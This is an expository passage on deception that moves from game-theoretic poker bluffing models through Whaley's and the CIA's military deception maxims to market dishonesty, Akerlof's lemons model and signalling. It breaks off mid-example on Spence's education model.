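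The bettor does best to bluff with the worst hands. Middling hands are no better for bluffing, because the caller only calls with hands above 5/9, which beat every hand the bettor might bluff with. Every bluff therefore earns the same 2/9, while better hands earn more by checking. A hand of 0.05 earns only 0.10 by checking, so the bettor gains by bluffing with it. A hand of 0.5 earns 1 by checking, and bluffing would give up most of that. Ferguson and Ferguson note that professional gamblers already knew to bluff with their worst hands.

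The next table shows what happens to a bettor who never bluffs and to one who bluffs with twice as many hands as he should. Both still bet every hand above 7/9.

| Hands the bettor bluffs with | His average result if the caller keeps calling above 5/9 | Hands the caller should call with | His average result once she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | Above 0.85 | −0.016 |
| Below 1/9 | 0.111 | Above 5/9 (other choices do as well) | 0.111 |
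| Below 2/9 | 0.099 | Above 0.15 | −0.066 |

Never bluffing and bluffing too much both cost the bettor very little against a caller who does not adjust. Once she adjusts to a bettor who never bluffs, two thirds of the calls he gets come from hands that beat him, and he would do better to check every hand and break even. When the bettor bluffs too much, half his bets are bluffs, and a caller who has adjusted calls nearly all his bets.

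The bluffs themselves earn surprisingly little. Of the bettor's average winnings of 9/81, or 1/9, of an ante, only 1/81 comes from betting the worst hands instead of checking them. The other 8/81 comes from betting the strong hands, because the caller has to pay off some of those bets with mediocre hands. Bernasconi, Lorenz and Spöhel, in *Von Neumann and Newman poker with a flip of hand values*, say the purpose of bluffing is to induce more calls. They also solved a version in which the lower hand wins the showdown with a known probability, as a weak starting hand in Texas hold'em can win if later cards improve it. As that probability rises from zero to one third, the caller has reason to call more bets even without bluffs to induce them, and the bettor bluffs less until he stops, while his average winnings rise from 1/9 to 1/6 of an ante.

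### Borel's version

Borel's own poker model, *la relance*, appeared in a 1938 book. It differs from von Neumann's in one rule: a first player who doesn't bet must fold. With a bet of 2, the caller should call with hands above 1/2. The first player should bet all his hands above 1/2 and half of those below it. He then bets three quarters of his hands and bluffs with one quarter, so one third of his bets are bluffs here too. On average, he loses 1/4 of an ante per round.

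Against a caller who makes no errors, it doesn't matter which hands below 1/2 the bettor bluffs with. A hand he doesn't bet is worth nothing, so he gives up no value by bluffing with a fairly good one. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the best of them, those between 1/4 and 1/2, because a caller who wrongly calls with a hand of, say, 0.4 will then lose to some of the bluffs.

They consider Borel's model the less realistic one, since a real poker player can usually check. But its logic does apply in real poker when a player is facing a bet. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy let the second player raise in von Neumann's game. She bluffs with the hands just below those she would call with and folds the worst ones, because folding earns nothing whatever she holds. One third of her pot-sized raises are bluffs.

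### Kuhn's three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the American mathematician Harold Kuhn remarked that people generally thought psychological elements such as bluffing put poker beyond mathematics. His game uses only three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player antes 1 and draws a card. The first player can bet 1 or pass. If he passes, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

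A player who holds the 3 never folds, and one who holds the 1 never calls. The remaining choices have these probabilities at equilibrium, where *g* can be any number from 0 to 1:

| Card | First player opens with a bet | First player calls after passing | Second player bets after a pass | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g*/3 | Never | 1/3 | Never |
| 2 | Never | (*g* + 1)/3 | Never | 1/3 |
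| 3 | *g* | Always | Always | Always |

The second player bets every 3 and one third of her 1s, so a quarter of her bets are bluffs. A first player with the 2 risks 1 to win 3 by calling, so his expected gain from calling is 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. This is the same condition as in von Neumann's game, with a bet half the size of the pot. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. In those where he bets, he bets with the 3 three times as often as with the 1, the same ratio as the second player. He can also pass with every 3, which Kuhn called underbidding, and wait for the second player to bet.

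The value of the game is easiest to work out when *g* = 0, because the first player then always opens with a pass. If he has the 1, his average result is −1 whichever card the second player holds. If he has the 2, it is 2/3 against the 1 and −4/3 against the 3. If he has the 3, it is 4/3 against the 1 and 1 against the 2. The results for these six equally likely deals add up to −1/3, so he loses an average of 1/18 per round.

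Kuhn suggested that the first player loses because he has to take the initiative, though he noticed that the initiative seemed to be an advantage in von Neumann's model. Later work suggests that the first player loses because the second player may bet after a check. Krityakierne, Thatanipanonda and Zeilberger (2024), in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, solved the three-card game under von Neumann's rules, which don't let the second player bet, and found that the first player wins 1/18 instead of losing 1/18 as in Kuhn's game. For hands between 0 and 1, Ferguson and colleagues found that letting the second player bet after a check changes the first player's result from a win of 1/9 to a loss of 1/12.

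Bluffing in Kuhn's game depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs, and the game is fair. When the second player holds the 1, her opponent has the 3 half the time. A bluff loses her two more antes if he has the 3, and gains her two antes if he has the 2 and folds. So even if he always folded the 2, her bluffs would only break even.

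### More than one size of bet

Kuhn's players need a random device because they must bluff with the same card on some deals and not on others. Von Neumann's bettor doesn't need one, because he always bluffs with a hand of 0.05 and never with 0.2, and the random deal makes his bluffs unpredictable. Norman (2012), in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy*, objected that actual poker players make a big bluff with the worst possible hand only some of the time. Norman also proved that von Neumann's equilibrium no longer exists if the bettor can choose between even two bet sizes.

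Suppose the bettor may bet 1 as well as 2, and both players try to keep to the old solution, in which he only ever bets 2. The caller can't make the smaller bet unattractive for every hand he might hold. To stop him from bluffing with it on his worst hands, she must call it at least 16/27 of the time. But if she calls it more than 12/27 of the time, a bettor with a hand of 7/9 does better by betting 1 than by checking, because she will call with enough worse hands.

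D. J. Newman solved the game with bets of any size in 1959, in *A Model for "Real" Poker*. His bettor checks with hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Above 4/7 he bets more the better his hand is, and below 1/7 he bluffs with bets of the same sizes. The value of the game is 1/7 of the ante. Each weak hand still has one fixed bet, so a bet of 2, for example, comes from either the hand 1/14 or the hand 25/28.

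Norman (2014), in *Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker*, argued that this solution fails as well. If those two hands are equally likely, half the bets of 2 are bluffs, and a caller who risks 2 to win 4 should call with any hand between them. Norman fixes this by having a player with a weak hand choose the bet size at random. With the hand 1/14, the player bets 2 only half the time and spreads the other bets over many other amounts. One third of the bets of 2 are then bluffs, so the caller is again indifferent between calling and folding, and the value of the game is still 1/7.

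Bernasconi and colleagues instead weight the two hands by how quickly the bettor's hand changes as the bet changes. The weak hands that bet between 2 and 2.1 span a range only about half as wide as the strong hands that do, so about one third of bets close to 2 are bluffs. With this weighting, which seems more natural for hands from a continuous range, Newman's solution is an equilibrium as it stands. Norman's argument against von Neumann's solution still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the hands are weighted. But Newman's players show that bluffing without a random device is still possible when there is a second bet size.

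Each bet by Newman's bettor narrows his hand to two possibilities. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this would be a poor strategy if the other player could raise. Real poker has raises, several rounds and a finite deck, and programs later computed randomized strategies for it.

### Does an expected bluff deceive?

At equilibrium, the caller knows the exact frequency of the bluffs. It is therefore debatable whether they deceive her.

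There is a good case that bluffs deceive. Stanford University's account describes bluffing as a strategy meant to deceive other players and hide information from them. Albert Carr, quoted by Theology of Work, called "cunning deception" vital in poker and said that nobody thinks worse of the game for it, an attitude he wanted to extend to business. Bluffing can also make the caller lose. If she has 0.5 and folds to a bluff with 0.05, she gives up a pot she would have won, and she would have called if she had seen the bettor's hand. The bet also misinforms her by Skyrms's measure of information. It raises the probability that the bettor's hand is above 7/9, which is false, from 2/9 to 2/3, an increase of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

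But the same bet raises the probability that his hand is below 1/9, from 1/9 to 1/3. That is also 1.6 bits, this time in favour of the truth. The caller correctly thinks that one bet in three is a bluff. Given what she knows, folding isn't an error, because calling would earn the same on average.

The player who is bluffed has also agreed to play. Lubet (2003), a law professor comparing games with trials, draws on the historian Johan Huizinga's description of play as a voluntary activity that steps out of real life into a temporary sphere with its own character. The player's agreement helps explain why nobody blames the bluffer, but it is a weaker argument that no deception took place, since a newcomer can agree to play poker and still believe that every large bet means a strong hand.

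The better argument is that the caller's estimate is correct, which makes the equilibrium bluff look more like hiding the true than showing the false. The bettor makes the same bet with weak and strong hands, so the caller can't tell them apart, much as an observer can't tell which of a dozen identical lorries carries the headquarters. The caller loses money because she lacks information, even though she believes nothing false.

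Real players rarely know each other's frequencies, so a bluffer can deceive in the ordinary sense. Suppose he has convinced the caller that he never bluffs, perhaps by showing her only his strong hands. She will then call only with hands above 0.85. If he bluffs with everything below 2/9, he wins about 0.25 of an ante per round, more than twice the equilibrium value. If she finds out and adjusts, he loses 0.066 of an ante per round.

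## Rules for deceiving an army, 1969 to 1988

A staff officer can't calculate how often an enemy should fake a landing, the way a poker player can calculate how often an opponent should bluff, but he can study earlier wars. In *Stratagem*, Barton Whaley (1969), who later classified the methods of deception with Bell, compared 168 military operations from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968, nearly all of them by forces of at least a division.

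By 1980 the collection had grown to 232 engagements and covered the years up to 1973. The CIA used it in *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a report with ten rules for deceivers. Whaley also worked on the report. The US Army put all ten rules in a field manual in 1988.

### How Whaley counted

Whaley first listed all 68 operations he could find that involved strategic surprise or deception. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and, for comparison, 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception. For each one he recorded details such as the date, the weather, the forces, the casualties, earlier false alarms and how far the attacker achieved his aims.

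He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim failed to predict, so that neither implied the other. A victim could be wrong about whether an attack was coming at all, or about its time, place, strength or style, such as a new weapon. Leaving out one case that he added too late, the counts are:

| | Surprise | No surprise | Share with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
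| Deception | 74 | 10 | 88% |
| No deception | 30 | 53 | 36% |

In the CIA's larger set the shares are 93% and about a third.

Secrecy alone explained very few of the surprises. The victim had at least some warning in every case, because a large force takes weeks to assemble and too many people see it. Whaley concluded that an attacker should expect leaks and give the enemy another plausible explanation for them.

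American planners learned of these results at a seminar in April 1972. According to a summary in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1972), of 50 attacks with intense surprise, 17 far exceeded their objectives and one ended in defeat. Of 50 attacks without surprise, one far exceeded its objectives and 30 ended in defeat. The summary gives an average casualty ratio of 1 to 15 in the attacker's favour with surprise, and 1 to 1.7 without.

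Whaley's book has nearly the same ratios, 1 to 14.5 and 1 to 1.7, but it warns that a few mass surrenders account for much of the difference. An average of ratios is very sensitive to such cases. If an attacker wins one battle with 29 enemy losses for each of his own and loses the next by the same margin, his average is still about 14.5 enemy losses for each of his own. Whaley therefore removed the most extreme tenth of the cases, which reduced the ratios to 1 to 5.3 and 1 to 1.1. The summary leaves these figures out. Surprise still goes with a large advantage, but about a third of the size that the planners heard. The trimmed figures also separate surprise from deception:

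| Operation | Cases | Enemy losses for each of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

Two other claims in the summary go further than the book. According to the summary, deception was the main cause of, or a significant factor in, 82% of strategic surprises and 57% of tactical ones. In the book, these figures are only the shares of surprises in which the attacker also used deception (49 of 60 and 25 of 44). The summary also quotes Whaley as saying that deception makes the chances of surprise eight times better. By his counts, surprise was about two and a half times as frequent with deception as without it.

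The American military historian Trevor Dupuy also quantified the effect of surprise. According to The Dupuy Institute, he multiplied combat power by about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise. He chose these values by judgement and never validated them against his own data.

### Did deception cause the surprise?

In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley wrote that only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deceptions. About halfway through, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. Very uneven casualties also made him look. He therefore searched hardest in the battles where surprise had succeeded, and such a search would link deception to surprise even if deception had no effect.

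Failed deceptions are also harder to find. If the enemy never noticed a dummy camp, his archives will not mention it, and the planners have little reason to write about it. A historian may then count the battle as one without deception. Suppose this happened in 30 of the 53 battles in Whaley's comparison group. Surprise would then have followed 74 of 114 deceptions (65%) and 30 of the other 53 operations (57%), and most of the difference would be gone. Thirty is probably too many, but nobody knows the right number.

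Whaley used a convenience sample, and he called operations with neither surprise nor deception "grossly under-represented". If the sample had ten times as many of them, the share of operations without deception that achieved surprise would fall from 36% to 5%, which would strengthen his conclusion. So the 36% can't be used to estimate how often attackers surprise their enemies without deception. *Military Deception in Focus* used a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, while earlier estimates had exceeded 80%.

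Historians also have to decide what counts as a success. After Hitler gave up his plan to invade England in 1940, Germany kept pretending that it would invade. Whaley counted this as a successful deception, because the British went on expecting an invasion for more than a year. The US Army's 1988 field manual, *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, lists two German plans from the same campaign, Shark and Harpoon, among its examples of failure. Shark was meant to simulate an invasion of south-east England by eight infantry divisions, but the Germans had only 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats for it.

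Commanders who use deception may also be more skilled in other ways, and may have better intelligence, better-trained troops and more time to prepare, all of which help to win battles. Whaley's data rule out one simple alternative explanation for their success, that they had more men. After the First World War, attackers with surprise did at least as well as planned in 46 of 67 operations, and attackers without it in only 5 of 34. The two groups outnumbered their enemies by almost the same margin, about 1.2 to 1 and 1.1 to 1, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in skill.

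Not all of the CIA's ten maxims depend on these counts. The US Army, which adopted the maxims, acknowledged that some come from social science, decision analysis and game theory, and that others are anecdotal and "generally untested in the formal sense".

### Expectations and false alarms

Magruder's principle is that it is easier to maintain an enemy's belief than to change it. Fortitude followed this principle, unlike Cockade. In the CIA's data, the attacker achieved surprise in 106 of 110 cases where the deception fitted what the enemy expected, and in 17 of 21 where it did not. Each group had four failures, and if the fit made no difference, chance would put four or more of the eight in the smaller group only about 2% of the time. However, a historian who knows that a plan worked may be more likely to judge that it fitted the enemy's expectations.

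Germany's defence of the Balkans shows how much an existing belief can influence where an army keeps its troops. Churchill argued for attacking Europe through the Mediterranean, its "soft under-belly", and Hitler feared a landing in the Balkans until the end of the war. By Whaley's count, Germany had 28 divisions there on the day of the Normandy landing, and the Allies had none. The British had feigned a threat to Greece in 1943, but Whaley could not establish whether they did anything later to encourage Hitler's fear. If they did, it took little effort, because he was already convinced.

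Conditioning works by repetition. People often miss a large change if it arrives in small steps, and they stop reacting to a warning that has been wrong before. In early 1942, while the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* were at Brest, the Germans jammed British coastal radars at the same time every day. The radar operators came to blame the interference on the atmosphere, and did so again when the ships broke out on 12 February. The RAF likewise routinely sent Mosquitoes to Berlin before using them in the feint for Peenemünde.

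Conditioning can also work without any lies. For years the Soviet Union announced military exercises in Europe and held them each time. In the summer of 1968 it announced exercises as cover for its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. In a talk prepared for the 1972 seminar, Davis and Grabo, two American specialists in warning intelligence, recalled that many analysts reported the exercises more or less as announced. Some still wrote about them as real exercises after the invasion.

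False alarms can also occur without a deceiver. In Whaley's book, the victim was surprised in 17 of the 20 operations (85%) that followed at least one false alarm, and in 59% of the rest. But in at least five of those 17, some of the earlier warnings had been correct, and the attacker had postponed. Hitler repeatedly put off his attack in the west in 1939 and 1940, and each delay discredited informants such as Hans Oster, a German military intelligence officer, who had passed on the true date. Such delays were common in Whaley's study, where 44% of the operations started late.

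In the CIA's later figures, the rate of surprise is 92% after false alarms and 67% without them. The US Army misread this comparison. Its manual gives 67% as the rate for deceptions without false alarms, but that figure covers all operations without false alarms, many of which involved no deception. Among deceptions alone, surprise followed in all 23 cases with false alarms and in 106 of the 115 without (92%). An attacker who already planned to deceive therefore gained at most eight percentage points by adding false alarms, while the manual's figures imply a gain of about 25 or more.

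### Channels and feedback

Jones's lemma is named after R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the target gets more information channels, and easier as the deceiver controls more of them. A rubber tank can look real in a photograph, but a heat sensor will detect no warm engine, and a local farmer may have seen two men carry it.

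Suppose each channel the deceiver doesn't control has a 20% chance of exposing the story, independently of the others. The chance that the story stays unexposed is then 80% with one such channel, 51% with three, and 11% with ten.

Controlled channels help because the target mistakes them for independent ones. Suppose an analyst thinks a landing at Calais has even odds. Three agents then report that it is coming, and he considers each report four times as likely if the landing is real than if it isn't. Treating the reports as independent, he multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 1. If one case officer wrote all three, they should count as one report at most, and if that officer works for the enemy, they may be no evidence at all. The Germans were in this position with their agents in Britain before Normandy, and they had too few aircraft over much of southern England to check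 the agents' reports.

A deceiver also needs feedback to learn whether the target has received the story and what he has done about it. In 1944 the British had Ultra, which showed that German troops were staying in Norway. Allied planners took this as proof that their feigned threat to Norway was working. The US Army calls this assessment completely wrong, since Hitler would have kept the troops there anyway. Ultra showed accurately where the divisions were, but not why they stayed. To learn that, the planners would have needed to read what Hitler's staff thought of the story, as they did with Garbo's report of 9 June, or to see the Germans do something they would not otherwise have done.

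### Several threats or one convincing lie

According to the CIA report, the distinction between ambiguity and misdirection deception comes from Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*. A small model shows how the two compare.

An attacker can strike any of *n* sites, and the defender can protect only one. If all the sites look equally likely and the defender has to guess, the attacker finds his site undefended with probability

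$$\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The chance of success is 0 with one possible site, 1/2 with two (as in the coin game) and 2/3 with three, so the first additional threat helps most. Whaley pointed out that going from three threats to nine at least triples the work of planning, signalling and building dummies. The chance of success rises only from 67% to 89%.

The threats must also be credible, individually and as a set. The planners of the invasion of Sicily abandoned feigned threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa. They thought the Germans would not believe in so many landings, and that Sicily would stand out as almost the only place not threatened.

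Misdirection can do better than this if the enemy believes it. Whaley wanted the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". But with only two sites, an enemy who rejects the false one will defend the real one. If the bait works 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, which is less often than with three equally credible threats. Whaley's solution was to combine the two methods, using one site as bait and another as a spare. An enemy who doesn't take the bait must still guess between the two remaining sites, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8.

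### When to spend a ruse

Some ruses work best the first time, because using them shows the enemy how they work. The British debate over Window was about one such ruse. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how good an opportunity has to be before a deceiver should use such a ruse.

Suppose an opportunity comes up every month, and its value *s* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Using the ruse earns 3*s* and destroys it. Waiting costs *s*, much as the RAF lost bombers on raids it flew without the metal strips. There is also a risk of 0.1 during each wait that the ruse is lost, for example because the enemy finds out about it. Call the average value of still having the ruse, before the next opportunity appears, *V*. The deceiver should use it whenever *s* is above some threshold *t*, at which using and waiting are worth the same:

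$$3t = -t + 0.9V.$$

The value *V* is the average result over all the opportunities that might appear. The deceiver uses the ruse on those above *t*, and pays to wait on those below it:

$$V=\int_t^1 3s\,ds-\int_0^t s\,ds+0.9\,tV = 1.5-2t^2+0.9\,tV.$$

The first equation gives 0.9*V* = 4*t*. Substituting this into the second leaves 1.8*t*² − 4*t* + 1.35 = 0, so *t* is about 0.42.

With this threshold, having the ruse is worth 1.84 on average. A deceiver who uses it at the first opportunity, however poor, gets 1.50. One who waits for an opportunity above 0.9 loses 0.63 on average, because the losses from waiting add up and the ruse is often lost before he can use it. If the only drawback of waiting were the risk of losing the ruse, the threshold would be 0.63.

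The threshold falls to 0.36 if the ruse survives use half the time and the risk of losing it between opportunities stays the same, because the deceiver then gives up less by using it. The US Army thinks planners often exaggerate the danger of using up a ruse. Metal strips still worked against radar in the 1980s, and intelligence services have kept trusting double agents despite strong evidence against them.

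Axelrod's rule means that an opponent may be honest for years and then lie when it matters most. Davis and Grabo made a similar point about the missiles that the Soviet Union secretly sent to Cuba in 1962. Soviet leaders could not lie constantly to the American president and still be believed, and their denials about the missiles had some credibility because they lied to him so rarely.

### Advice for the target

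A target can use the same maxims defensively:

| Maxim | What the deceiver does | What the target can do |
|---|---|---|
| Magruder's principle | Supports what the target already believes | Check welcome evidence as strictly as unwelcome evidence |
| Conditioning | Makes preparations look routine | Compare this week with several months ago, and ask whether an attack that didn't come was only postponed |
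| Jones's lemma | Fills the channels he controls | Look for a channel he can't reach, and ask whether several reports have one author |
| Feedback | Watches how the target reacts | Hide the reaction, or stage a false one |
| Ambiguity | Adds credible threats | Keep a reserve that can reach several sites |
| Misdirection | Offers one convincing falsehood | Ask what the evidence would look like if it were a plant |
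| Axelrod's rule | Saves the ruse for high stakes | Don't rely on honesty in small matters when the stakes are high |

This advice is hard to follow. Whaley found that experience in deceiving others gave almost no protection against being deceived. Even the British, who were experienced deceivers, were easy to fool. His sample probably exaggerates how easy targets were to fool, because deceptions that the target saw through are among those most likely to be missing from it. He also wrote that a commander who suspects a trick but can't identify it can trust his own judgement, guess at random, panic, or try to defend every site, which takes several times the enemy's strength.

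Suspicion also leads to mistakes. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium, carrying officers with the plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. The officers tried to burn the plans but failed. The Belgians thought the Germans couldn't be so careless and decided that the plans were a trick, but the plans were genuine. In North Africa, by contrast, the Germans were too trusting. The British let them capture an armoured car containing a false map that showed good ground where the going was rough. The Germans relied on the map and drove towards the British positions at Alam el Halfa.

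A stricter analyst would have been more likely to reject the map, but also more likely to reject the plans. Suppose 20 of every 100 captured documents are plants, and an analyst rejects 80% of the plants and 30% of the genuine documents. He then rejects 16 plants and 24 genuine documents. So a rule of distrusting every lucky find can do more harm than good, unless the analyst has some independent way of checking.

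Whaley proposed a way to check for deception that does not depend on general suspicion. Intelligence officers who identified a dummy tank usually just removed it from their count of real ones. He suggested that they also plot the dummies on a separate map. The pattern might show where the enemy wanted them to expect an attack, and they could then compare it with rumours and troop movements.

In 1972, few people in American intelligence could have done this. Davis and Grabo described the average analyst as "almost totally unprepared" for deception. Their own National Indications Center had nine warning analysts, and the Pentagon library's card catalogue had no entry under "Warning" or "Deception". In *On Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) found no public confirmation that a working counter-deception capability existed, though he cautioned that the public record was "notoriously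 murky".

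## Hidden quality and unreliable claims in markets, 1968 to 1982

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", Albert Carr tried to extend the poker player's view of bluffing to business. He argued that business is a competition with its own rules, that the law sets those rules, and that a manager who follows private morality will lose to others who don't. He used "bluffing" to mean conscious misstatement, exaggeration and concealment of relevant facts. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, quotes his warning that an executive who never bluffs "is ignoring opportunities permitted under the rules". One of Carr's examples was a job applicant who lies about his age and the magazines he reads.

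### Have customers agreed to play?

Poker players choose to play and can leave the game, but many people can't leave the market because they need food, housing and work. Gillespie (1983), in *The Business of Ethics*, replied to Carr that people spend part of their lives earning the money for the goods they buy, and so have a right not to be misled about those goods. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, adds that a business deal usually affects people who took no part in it. If a drug company overpays for a packaging machine because the salesman lied, patients may pay more for their medicine.

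In Sherwood's main example, a salesman named Zach has had no enquiries about a machine, and his boss would sell it for very little. Zach tells his customer, Abe, that other buyers are interested and that his boss forbids discounts. The two settle on 20% off. Sherwood argues that they can't have tacitly agreed to such lies, because Abe would then ignore whatever Zach said about discounts, and Zach would have no reason to say it.

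Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, answers with the example of a party game called Liar, Liar, whose rules require players to lie. The players consent to being deceived, but the lies can still deceive them because they don't know which statements are false. Strudler doubts that many negotiators consent to lies, so he argues instead that they assume a risk. A man who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may bluff him has not consented to bluffs, but he can't complain about them, because he knew what he was joining and it would be unfair to make the others change their game. Strudler applies this argument only to lies about the worst price a negotiator would accept, and only in a fair setting.

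The comparison with poker is weaker than either side suggests. A bluff affects even a player who fully expects it, because she must pay to stay in the hand. Neither man pays anything when Zach makes his remark, so it influences Abe only as far as Abe believes it. Poker is also zero-sum, while a sale can benefit both sides. Kirkpatrick makes this point and concludes that bluffing has no place in negotiation, but he also lets a buyer lie to protect his top price, which concedes a good deal to Carr. Gillespie concedes that a person may be blameless for lying where everyone lies and honesty would ruin them, but holds that the practice is still wrong and people ought to change it. Carr's argument doesn't address whether the practice should change.

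### Fraud and sales talk

Carr's rule was to obey the law, but the law forbids some of what he called bluffing. In American common law, a seller commits fraud if he knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact to win a sale, and the buyer reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Courts don't treat vague or boastful praise, called puffery, as fraud, on the theory that no sensible buyer relies on it. In 1918 the judge Learned Hand considered a case against a company that had sold the rights and equipment for a vacuum cleaner. He ruled that its praise of the machine's efficiency was puffery, but that its claim that nobody had yet put the machine on the market was a statement of fact, which a jury could find fraudulent.

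A used-car seller might say or do any of the following:

| What the seller says or does | Usual treatment in American law |
|---|---|
| "A joy to drive" | Puffery |
| "It has never been in a crash", when it has | Fraud, if the buyer reasonably relies on it |
| "I can't go below $5,000", when he can | Usually allowed |
| Says nothing about a failing gearbox | Often allowed in a private sale |
| Puts thick oil in the gearbox to quieten it | Can be fraud, because he actively hides the fault |

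Zach is probably safe, according to Sherwood. Courts could treat invented interest from other buyers as fraud but have rarely done so. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers even exempt statements about price and acceptable settlements. But the theory behind puffery has an obvious weakness, because sellers would hardly spend so much money on vague praise if it affected no one.

### Akerlof's used cars

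A market can fail even if nobody says anything false. The American economist George Akerlof showed this in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) with a model of used cars, where "lemons" are bad cars. Each owner knows his car's quality, *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at one price, *p*.

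An owner sells only if his car is worth no more to him than the price. The cars on sale therefore range in quality from 0 to *p*, and their average is *p*/2. A buyer will pay at most

$$1.5\times\frac{p}{2}=\frac{3p}{4},$$

which is less than *p*. If the price falls to what buyers will pay, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the new price is again too high:

| Price | Share of cars on sale | Average quality | Most that buyers will pay |
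|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Nobody trades at any price above zero. The average car is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so the lost gain from trade averages half a unit per car.

The market fails because owners know more about their cars than buyers do, and buyers are aware of this. If the owners were as uncertain as the buyers, they would value any car at 1, buyers would value it at 1.5, and every car could sell at a price in between.

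Whether the market collapses completely depends on the numbers assumed. If buyers valued cars at twice what owners do or more, every car could sell. If the lowest quality were 0.5 instead of 0, with the highest still 2, the price would settle at 1.5, and owners would sell all but the best third of the cars. Americans buy tens of millions of used vehicles a year, so Akerlof's example plainly doesn't describe that market, and he said he chose cars for clarity rather than realism. In 1982 the economist Eric Bond compared pickup trucks that owners had bought used with trucks of the same age still with their first owners, and found that those bought used needed no more major repairs.

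Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out, and those who remain cost more to insure. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65. Part of that difference may simply be due to retirement, since most medical insurance came through employers and people lost it when they retired.

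### What dishonest sellers cost honest ones

Suppose a good car is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth nothing to anyone. Every seller says his car is good. If buyers know that 20% of the cars are lemons, competition among them drives the price to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The owner of a good car then gets 0.6 less than the 3 he would get if buyers could identify the lemons. Buyers break even on average because the 0.6 they gain on each good car offsets the 2.4 they lose on each lemon.

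If 40% of the cars are lemons, buyers will pay only 1.8. Owners of good cars then keep them, so buyers can expect only lemons and pay nothing. The dishonest sellers have destroyed the trade they depended on. Akerlof therefore included in the cost of dishonesty both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that fraud drives out.

The owner of a good car can say that it is good, but the owner of a lemon will say the same. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, describe this as language turning into cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make at no expense and that listeners cannot check at the time. In their model some people dislike lying, but the presence of honest people makes trade more likely only if goods or statements are traceable enough to prevent arbitrage, in which dishonest traders profit from the trust that honest ones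 have earned.

### Guarantees and reputation

Guarantees can let buyers tell good cars from lemons. Suppose a repair costs $1,000, and that a good car needs one 10% of the time and a lemon 60% of the time. A promise to pay for the repair then costs the owner of a good car $100 on average and the owner of a lemon $600. If buyers pay $400 more for a car with a guarantee, the owner of a good car gains $300 by offering one, while the owner of a lemon would lose $200. Buyers can therefore infer that a car with a guarantee is good, even if they don't trust the seller.

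If a seller can break his promise, guaranteeing a lemon costs him no more than guaranteeing a good car. A private owner, for example, can move away after the sale and pay nothing. Buyers may also drive carelessly when someone else pays for repairs, which makes guarantees expensive even for honest sellers.

Reputation gives a dealer a reason to be honest because cheating loses him later sales. Suppose he earns $100 on an honest sale and $500 by passing off a lemon, after which nobody buys from him again. If each honest sale has an 80% chance of leading to another, he can expect five sales in all, and honesty earns him $500 on average, the same as cheating. If the chance is lower, cheating earns more. Someone who sells to passing tourists therefore has little reason to be honest, and neither does a dealer who is about to retire or can reopen under a new name. Axelrod's rule also implies that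 someone with a good reputation may still lie when the stakes are high enough.

The dealer must also have a profit to lose. If competition drove his honest profit to zero, he would lose nothing by cheating. Akerlof observed that in India, where outside investors feared that managers would rob them, firms with a reputation for honesty earned a monopoly profit from it. He gave a similar explanation for why village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50% interest when the large city banks charged 6% to 10%. The moneylenders knew their borrowers, whereas an outsider who borrowed from a bank and lent in the village would have attracted the people they had refused. This knowledge protected the moneylenders from bad debts but also from competition, so the high rates may reflect both.

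### Spence's costly signals

A guarantee is a costly signal, an action that conveys information because it costs less for those whose message is true. The economist Michael Spence worked out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his main example.

Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart but can see how many years of education each has. A year of education costs a less productive worker 1, in effort and money, and a more productive worker 0.5. For simplicity, education doesn't make workers more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* years of education and 1 to everyone else.

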